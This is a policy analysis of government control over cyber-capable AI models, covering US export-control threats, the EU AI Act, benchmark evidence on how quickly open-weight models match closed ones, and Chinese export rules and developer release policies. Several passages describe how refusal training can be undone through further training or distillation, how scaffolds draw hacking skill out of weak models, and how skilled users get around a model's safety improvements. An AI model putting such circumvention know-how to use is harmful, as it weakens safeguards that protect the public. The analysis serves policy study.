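In an interview reported on 19 October in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, to check the behaviour of AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. The Cato Institute later paraphrased him as saying that the government would "likely" impose such controls again. The statement in The Information is more conditional, which makes it a more effective threat because a company can avoid the penalty by cooperating.

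*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael also said in the interview that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model in June and was under export controls within two hours. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. Even if Michael's version is wrong, other developers can learn from it how little time they may have and what he might count as a refusal.

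Michael does not want the state to own AI developers, though his position does not rule out soft nationalisation. Although the administration has taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, he answered "I hope not" when an interviewer asked him in September about stakes in AI developers, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

Whether the United States already has soft nationalisation depends largely on whether a developer can refuse to give the government early access to its models. Developers are formally free to refuse, but cooperating seems to be the safer choice. Early access is a fairly small burden if officials can test the model while the company finishes its own checks, although their request for nearly final versions makes some delay more likely. Refusing might have no consequences, or it might lead to another order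 like the one in June, which kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. When cooperating is this easy, even a threat that the government would probably not carry out can be enough to persuade a developer.

Broad participation in the review would not show that companies felt coerced, since many might have volunteered anyway. We would learn more if a developer openly declined the review and then either released its model without interference or received a letter from the Commerce Department. No such case seems to be public. The closest is OpenAI's decision in June to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Because OpenAI complied, we don't know what would have happened if it had refused.

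Companies still decide what to build and what to charge. Ordinary customers regained access to Fable 5 and later got GPT-6 Astra with its advanced cyber functions blocked. SBS (2026), a South Korean broadcaster, reports that Michael wanted companies to guard against corporate espionage themselves and did not favour more government control for that purpose. Soft nationalisation therefore fairly describes how the government can influence a model's first weeks and first users, but it describes the rest of the business much less well.

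### The missing statute

In its later article, the Cato Institute objects mainly to how few rules bind the government. The companies' duties have grown, but no statute written for the purpose defines when officials may act against a model. Officials don't have to meet a threshold, publish their reasons or offer an appeal. Cato thinks Michael's remark could amount to jawboning, in which officials threaten sanctions to obtain an agreement that is voluntary only in name. It fears that a president could use the same power to punish a company whose model he considered "too woke".

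Parts of this criticism go too far. Lutnick did cite a statute in June, although it was a poor fit, and one of Anthropic's customers was able to sue. The complaint about thresholds is stronger. The NSA's threshold is classified, and nobody has defined "cooperate", so a careful company cannot work out how to avoid sanctions.

The fear of political punishment is speculative but has some basis in Michael's interview. SBS reports that he would keep Anthropic's models out of the Pentagon as long as the company built its moral principles into them. A company may reasonably worry when an official who objects to its values also runs the system for reporting its mistakes.

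The administration's main argument is that binding rules would slow American developers without stopping anyone else. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, said there was "no magical kill switch" that would make adversaries stop too. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said companies have the first responsibility to vet their products, but the government should independently verify their claims. Michael prefers to enforce existing laws after something goes wrong rather than follow what he calls the European approach of regulating in advance. He doubted that any regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

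These are decent arguments against writing technical limits into a statute, because a level of hacking skill that only one company's model had in June might be common a year later, and Congress would struggle to keep up. They are much weaker against a statute on procedure. Congress could say which official decides, how soon the government must give reasons and where a company can appeal, and these rules would not go out of date when models improved.

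### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act has such a procedure. Its enforcement provisions for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA notes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can now evaluate a model to check whether a company complies when its documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model for the evaluation, and can then require the company to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

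The act requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model falls into the systemic-risk class, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but the developer can release the model without waiting for approval. The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is public, but computing power is a crude guide to hacking skill, which the NSA measures directly with tests that outsiders cannot check.

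| | US framework | September accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with export controls as a possible threat | Voluntary, though the Federal Trade Commission might punish broken promises | Binding, with fines |
| Models | Closed models that the NSA designates | Frontier models of the six signatories | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable |
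| Open-weight models | Excluded | No separate treatment | Included, with the full duties if they pose a systemic risk |
| Before release | Government access for up to 30 days | Company controls and outside audits | Notification and risk assessment, but no approval |
| Power to remove a model | None of its own | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to restrict a model. A ban on a leading American model would have been major news. It is less clear whether the Commission has started an evaluation, because one could proceed quietly.

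The Commission's power also applies to a smaller area than the US government's. Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, while a Commission decision would apply only to the EU market. Americans could keep using a closed model that was barred in the EU, and the Commission could not recall published weights. But the Commission has no intelligence service that would gain from exclusive use of a hacking model, so it has less reason than the US government to withhold one from the public for its own advantage.

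## How quickly other developers reproduce the capability

A government can hold back a capability only until a developer outside its control reaches the same level. Tests published during 2026 allow better estimates of how long that takes than Schneier's from June, which were not based on measurements. OpenAI matched most of Mythos Preview's published results within weeks. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed models by about six months, but by much more in writing exploits.

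### OpenAI's GPT-5.5

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published its results for GPT-5.5. According to figures Riegler and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The difference is too small to show which model was better.

GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network. Riegler and colleagues, citing the April results, report 2 completions in 10 attempts, while AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 3 in 10. AISI does not explain the change, and may have rerun or rescored some attempts. The later figure is probably the better one to use, but the choice matters little because ten attempts give such imprecise estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for two completions and 7% to 65% for three. Either result is compatible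 with Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 in April.

By the time of the later post, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved copy) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which no model had completed before. OpenAI had therefore matched the model Anthropic announced in April, but perhaps not the one Anthropic had in May. The gap on The Last Ones could be due to chance, because two equally good models that each succeed in a little under half of their attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time if each made ten attempts.

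AISI's shorter tasks cannot show which model was ahead. Six of them would take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Neither these tasks nor the simulated networks focus on browser exploits, where Mythos Preview had stood out most.

Three weeks was too short for OpenAI to copy Anthropic's model, so it must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement. Two companies with similar methods and budgets therefore seem to have reached a similar level at about the same time, as one would expect if hacking skill is a by-product of general progress. The interval between announcements is also a poor measure of the lag, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before April, and OpenAI's staff may have had GPT-5.5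 for just as long.

GPT-5.5 is good evidence that a single company cannot keep this level of capability to itself for long. It is weaker evidence against the case for state control, because both companies are American and can block cyber requests or close a customer's account.

It is harder to say how soon a rival will match whichever developer leads at the end of 2026. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over its hardened network, Zero Energy, in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These results show how fast OpenAI improved, but they can't show how fast other companies followed until AISI tests their models, which it expects to do later.

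### The joint test of Kimi K3

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer block requests or close accounts. Public availability therefore depends more on the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models than on the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

As recently as March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found that the best public models completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, but that none finished it. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together in the meantime. These are the main results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

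| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Completions of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports an average of 76% for the leading American models. All of Kimi K3's points came from steps short of running arbitrary code. A partial exploit can crash a browser or expose some of its memory, but it doesn't let the attacker run their own program.

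Kimi K3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview on the simulated network, which it completed once, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview first did. It still averaged only 17 steps, compared with 22 for the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April. A plausible reason for the uneven results is that attacking a weakly defended network mostly takes persistence with known techniques, whereas attacking a modern browser takes a rarer skill that does not come automatically with better programming.

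Kimi K3 was nevertheless a clear advance on GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average.

A success rate of one in ten may also be enough for an attacker who can retry. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. AISI's network had no defenders, but at a real company each failed attempt might alert someone.

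The results are preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with safeguards disabled, so ordinary customers may get far less from those models than the table shows. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network.

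Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed The Last Ones.

### Estimates of the lag

Just before Moonshot published the weights, AISI estimated how many months earlier open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) finds the closed model whose results an open-weight model roughly matches, then counts the months between their releases.

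AISI made this comparison on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a technically trained novice to ones that normally take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was its simulated networks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
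|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

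AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because it has few networks and a model's failure on one is hard to interpret. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It could have lacked a hacking skill or been unable to sustain a long operation. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

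*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a newer estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. The leading open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is in the upper part of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown.

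All these estimates measure the age of closed models that open ones have already matched, whereas a defender wants to know how long open models will take to match the best closed model now. The two lags would be the same if everyone improved at a steady pace, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an unusually large jump, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat it. At a constant lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but no public test appears to confirm that one did.

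According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI said in December that open-weight models might in 2027 become about as capable as the models that solved Zero Energy. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put this at roughly January to April. Such dates are uncertain, because even experts can misjudge the pace of progress. AISI's experts spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it to remain a challenge for much longer.

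A shorter lag also does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At this rate, with a lag of 6 to 10 months, the leader can handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the follower can. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the factor is 1.8 to 2.8.

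If the doubling time has since fallen to three months, however, a lag of 4 to 7 months would put open models behind by a factor of 2.5 to 5. They would be at least as far behind in ability as before, even though they were closer in time. AISI does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the start of a faster trend or a single jump. It cannot tell from its short tasks because the longest takes an expert 12 hours, which is now too easy for the models.

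Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. If an open model can already do what an attacker needs, the attacker gets more attempts for the same money. Extra attempts help less when the model gets stuck at a step it can't do.

### Small models with strong scaffolds

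A follower may not need to train a better model if a good scaffold can get frontier-level work out of a weak one. Riegler and colleagues ran the most extreme test of this idea, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The model found all nine planted flaws with the full scaffold, but without the scaffold's hand-written components it found none that a crash could confirm.

On its own, the model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines but correctly identified the type of flaw in only one, and it never produced an input that triggered any of the flaws. With the scaffold, the search took about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. Conventional analysis tools did nearly all of the searching, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model.

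The perfect score means little because the researchers had improved their scaffold through five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% only because it read the answers from comments in the program's code. The difference between the two conditions is more informative because both used the same model and program.

People who expect rivals to catch up can cite this result, because if most of the capability is in the scaffold, withholding a particular model leaves most of that capability available.

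But the result also supports restriction. Experts in software flaws spent months building the scaffold, and without it the small model was no threat. An attacker who lacks that expertise would gain much more from a frontier model that does not need such a scaffold. Keeping that model from the public would therefore stop many attackers, even if it did not stop experts.

Riegler and colleagues reply that restrictions mainly target state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who already have the expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it. The first point is probably right about states. The second depends on whether a published scaffold works on software its builders never saw, which their experiment can't show.

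AgentFlow, a 2026 system built by Liu and colleagues and described by Riegler and colleagues, is better evidence on that point. It keeps the model fixed and searches automatically for better scaffolds. The same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% across the publicly ranked scaffolds for one set of 89 computer tasks. The researchers then ran AgentFlow on a browser in everyday use, using an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters. It found ten previously unknown flaws, and the browser's maker confirmed them all, including two critical ones that allowed an escape from the sandbox.

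This took 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $80,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a successful criminal group. The result fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, but it is weaker evidence that they could write exploits. Kimi K3, a much larger model than the one AgentFlow used, could not turn any of ExploitBench's 41 known flaws into full code execution, though a better scaffold might have helped it too.

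Scaffolds also make a developer's own safety tests less reassuring. A test shows what the model did with the developer's scaffold and budget, so an outsider with a better scaffold may get more from the same model. Riegler and colleagues concede that this is the best argument for restricting access, since a developer that can't tell how dangerous its model might become has good reason to be cautious about releasing it. A developer that releases open weights has to do any such testing before it publishes them.

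They nevertheless conclude that this kind of capability has already spread, and that restricting a model now delays only particular exploits for particular products. That seems right for finding flaws and attacking weakly defended networks, but premature for writing browser exploits, at least with open-weight models.

### What slows followers

Training a model near the frontier takes a great deal of computing power, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power available for such models. They add that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a developer half a year behind has to spend what the leader spent six months ago, which is about 53% to 71% of what the leader spends now, before any savings from better methods. A large company can probably manage that, but most countries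 and nearly all smaller companies can't.

Computing power therefore limits how many developers can follow more than it slows the best of them. All the open-weight models in AISI's comparison came from Chinese companies, as did Kimi K3, so the public's lag would change considerably if a few Chinese developers withheld their weights. Running a published model is far cheaper than training one, and an attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

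Distillation saves a follower some research, but the follower can collect only the answers that the stronger model will give. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. This could be because American companies let ordinary customers use their models for programming but block requests for exploits. A follower could then learn to program from millions of ordinary answers while seeing very few good exploits.

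If that happened, the lag is partly a result of the restrictions. Limiting exploit writing to vetted users would have delayed rivals as well as criminals, and a company that dropped its filters because open models were catching up would help them catch up faster. Proponents of the catch-up argument usually assume that restrictions can't change the lag.

The evidence for this is limited, however. Outsiders do not know how much Moonshot relied on distillation, and Kimi K3 also trailed on the simulated network, so it may just have been a weaker model overall. Limits on distillation also do little to slow a company such as OpenAI, which reached a level similar to Anthropic's through its own research.

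Export controls could slow followers too, but they are much harder to apply to open weights than to a model that its developer hosts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that supply must pass through and that someone can block.

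Before it can publish an open-weight model, a developer needs advanced chips and perhaps access to a stronger model for distillation, and a government can restrict both. After publication, the likeliest remaining point of control is hosting. Casual users of a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on companies that run it for them, and those companies have to obey the law. A well-funded group can avoid these companies by running the model itself.

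An opinion article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the US government review open-weight models and ban those that fail. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The writer compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only people who obey them.

The comparison with gun laws is only partly convincing. A gun law can reduce the number of guns over time, but a single surviving copy of a file can replace all the others with almost no effort. Still, a ban could make a dangerous model harder to find and remove it from convenient hosting services, which would deter some unskilled users but do little against a foreign intelligence service.

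### Benchmarks and real attacks

An attacker's practical lag depends on which models they can use. The joint test compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were off, but a criminal without vetted access has to use those models with the safeguards on. For that criminal, an open-weight model that never refuses may be more useful, even though it is weaker. An intelligence agency with unrestricted access to the best closed model gets the full benefit of its greater ability.

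The tests also leave out much of what makes an attack difficult, including the initial break-in and any security team that might respond. Even Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks, had no real users or cloud services. Help Net Security reports that AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. If stealth improves more slowly than the skills AISI measures, open-weight models could match a closed model's score well before they become equally dangerous to a well-defended company.

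Many attackers may not need to wait for the best models. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on an application exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. Some of the attacks on applications may have used new flaws, but phishing and stolen passwords do not require a browser exploit. An open-weight model may already be good enough for this kind of work, and a few months' delay in reproducing Mythos Preview would make little difference to the victims.

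Attackers appear to be using AI more. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Arguing earlier against restricting models, Saxe pointed out that no surge in break-ins had appeared. The NCSC figure weakens that argument, although some of the reported attacks may have failed, and organisations may have become better at recognising AI's part in them. The figure also doesn't show whether the attackers used open-weight models, jailbroken closed ones or older assistants that wrote their phishing emails.

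## China's draft export ban and the limits set by Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, and Washington cannot order them to stop. How long a US restriction on a cyber-capable model remains effective therefore depends a good deal on whether they keep publishing their best models. If they do, most of the capabilities Washington restricts will probably reach the public within months. Without those releases, such capabilities would lose their fastest route to the public.

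*Red Lines* (June 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's models had passed 75 million downloads on Hugging Face by February, and that recent Chinese models had more downloads there than any other country's.

Chinese developers have published their models' weights mostly for business reasons. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that doing so cost them revenue but won them trust and users around the world. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish some of them. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government and several developers began to set limits on this openness.

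### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

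The legal basis is Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which requires the commerce ministry to draw up and adjust such catalogues with other departments. The ministries published their criteria and allowed a month for comments, whereas Lutnick sent Anthropic his order in a private letter and it took effect immediately.

In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wants to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, because attackers could turn it against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Exports of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws would need only a licence. Anthropic draws a similar line between prohibited and dual-use requests.

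The ban may not cover general-purpose models. In Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading, classification may depend on whether a system is aimed specifically or mainly at sensitive targets. Kimi K3 can attack a simulated company network, but it can also write essays and debug websites, so Moonshot could argue that it is not attack technology. If officials accepted that argument, the ban would cover purpose-built hacking tools but not the general models on which the catch-up argument depends.

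Those models come under a different entry, which would require a licence for the core technology of any large model that meets one of three criteria:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of qualities such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

None of these criteria measures hacking skill. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. No Z.AI model did, although the company's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. GLM-5.3 could still have qualified through a top-ten ranking. The ranking criterion is so broad that a developer might need a licence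 because its model ranked highly for safety.

### How the draft treats published weights

The draft covers weights explicitly, along with source code, architecture and training methods. What a company has to do depends on how the model reaches foreign users:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service, app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
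| The company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights published for anyone to download | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights handed to a particular foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

The draft treats published weights leniently, and this is the part that matters most for the catch-up argument. The ministry says that companies with an automatic licence will be able to export almost as soon as they report. The licence would mainly give officials notice of a release and a way to intervene if they later decided to be stricter. It presumably would not help a developer whose model fell under the ban, since licences are only for restricted technologies.

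The draft also takes the opposite position from the US order, which treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export. China's ministry says that moving a restricted model's weights abroad is an export, but using the model through an online service is not. A Chinese developer that keeps its weights at home and sells access would therefore avoid the licensing rules for large models. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source AI, but its rules would make it slightly simpler to keep a model closed than to release it openly.

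The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. But the draft's registration requirement has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before going ahead with any export of a listed technology, including exports they had already begun. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that had imposed registration while still in draft.

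It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as licensing them for use abroad. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk also notes that companies have a reason to hurry, because the rules will not apply to anything published before they become final. The draft could therefore speed up the release of large models in the short run.

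### What Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.AI did

Some developers became more cautious instead. In November, Ding and Anderson wrote in Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and stronger defensive ones. Alibaba went furthest. It presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so nobody can download the full version. This is a considerable change because Qwen is among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families.

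Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. No one seems to have independently tested either company's claim, so we don't know how much weaker the models are. Comparing K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 on AISI's networks would help show this for Moonshot's model.

Z.AI kept GLM-5.3 open but reviewed its security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Like Project Glasswing, this lets defenders hear about flaws before attackers get the model. GLM-5.3's place on Epoch AI's index suggests that the review did not make it weak at hacking.

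### DeepSeek's policy for publishing weights

On 3 December, DeepSeek went further than these one-off decisions and published a summary of a general policy for deciding which weights to release. A year earlier, it had said very little about safety. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model. DeepSeek may have run some anyway, since a source told the South China Morning Post in 2025 (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*) that the company tested for frontier risks internally.

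The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it a level, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
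| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict measures to reduce risk and approval by its ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines, which DeepSeek must record internally |

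DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its online service, because the filters on its servers are not included when someone downloads a model. Before publishing a model, it tests the model without those filters in all four areas. This is the right test for a model that other people will run on their own machines, but it does not cover what they might later train it to do.

The levels are relative, so a model can move down the scale as others improve. A DeepSeek model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 would have been L3 then. A year later, it would be L2 at most if closed models had moved well ahead, and L1 if Moonshot had already published a better model. DeepSeek's policy includes part of the catch-up argument, much like Anthropic's rule that Fable 5 may find flaws that other available models can find.

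A company that trails the best closed models by several months will seldom build an L3 model, so the strictest condition may rarely apply. L2 matters much more because it covers any model that would give the public a new level of open-weight capability. The outcome at that level depends on the red lines and the ethics committee, which has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, including management, safety, legal, policy and product. The committee can invite outside experts but does not have to. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and no public case yet shows the committee refusing a release.

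DeepSeek commissioned the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model and promised not to alter or veto the findings, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Concordia found that the August version was substantially safer than the April one, but that malicious users with enough technical skill could get around the improvements.

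### Fear of misuse, state pressure and money

The Chinese government and the developers mostly give safety as their reason, and they have grounds for concern. Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". The best evidence that some companies worried about misuse without a state order is Z.AI's review, which came two months before the draft.

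The changes at Tencent and Moonshot look more like a response to the government, since they became public within weeks of the draft. The commerce ministry had also consulted the main companies before it published anything, so they knew more than the public did. In early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. But the draft was not yet in force, so officials had no evident legal power under it to make Tencent remove cyber functions. The companies may have been anticipating an order, as American developers seem to have done after June.

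Commercial gain does little to explain why Tencent and Moonshot removed functions, because doing so gives them nothing more to sell. It better explains why Alibaba withheld its weights. A company that does this can charge everyone who uses the full model, and Alibaba's costs are rising. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The draft ban would not have forced Alibaba to withhold the weights, because it offers an automatic licence for publishing them. But Alibaba also reduced the model's offensive abilities, so money was probably not its only motive.

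The government's motives are mixed too. The same list includes solar panels and gene therapies, and misuse by hackers is no reason to control those. ChinaTalk classes the entry on frontier models as mainly protection of intellectual property and the cyber entries as mainly state security. 香港01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong, presents the whole list as a way to protect national assets and gain leverage against the United States. Beijing used the catalogue for the same purpose in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

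The rule on published weights counts against both explanations, at least for general models. A government mainly worried about misuse or trade secrets would hardly grant automatic licences for giving a model to everyone, including attackers. Beijing still seems to value the worldwide use that open models bring, and the draft's firmest limits seem to be on attack tools, private sales and foreign takeovers. Individual Chinese developers have so far done more than the draft would to keep strong hacking skills out of publicly downloadable models.

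### Whether removed skill can come back

How easily further training restores a missing skill depends on how the developer took it away.

If the developer only taught the model to refuse, the skill is still in the weights, and further training can remove the refusal. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a roughly analogous experiment on political censorship. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused or whitewashed politically sensitive questions, and the new model did not reliably inherit that behaviour. This suggests that habits a developer trains into a model can disappear from later versions, but it does not show that anyone can restore knowledge the model never had.

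Leaving attack material out of the training data is harder to undo, because anyone who wants to restore the skill has to supply good examples. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach is a good balance of cost and effectiveness but not perfect. It probably works worst for the skills that overlap most with ordinary programming, such as the persistence needed to attack a weakly defended network, because a developer could hardly remove them without making the model worse at other work.

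It may work better for browser exploits, a skill that Kimi K3 lacked despite its general ability. Adding that skill would take exploit examples that few people have and enough hardware to train a very large model. An intelligence agency could get both, but most criminals would have to wait for another group to share its altered copy, which anyone could then use.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

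By the time China published its draft, the two governments had made progress in talks on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two governments would also share their methods for testing advanced models. Neither side mentioned these talks in its statements after the summit, according to Hoje Macau.

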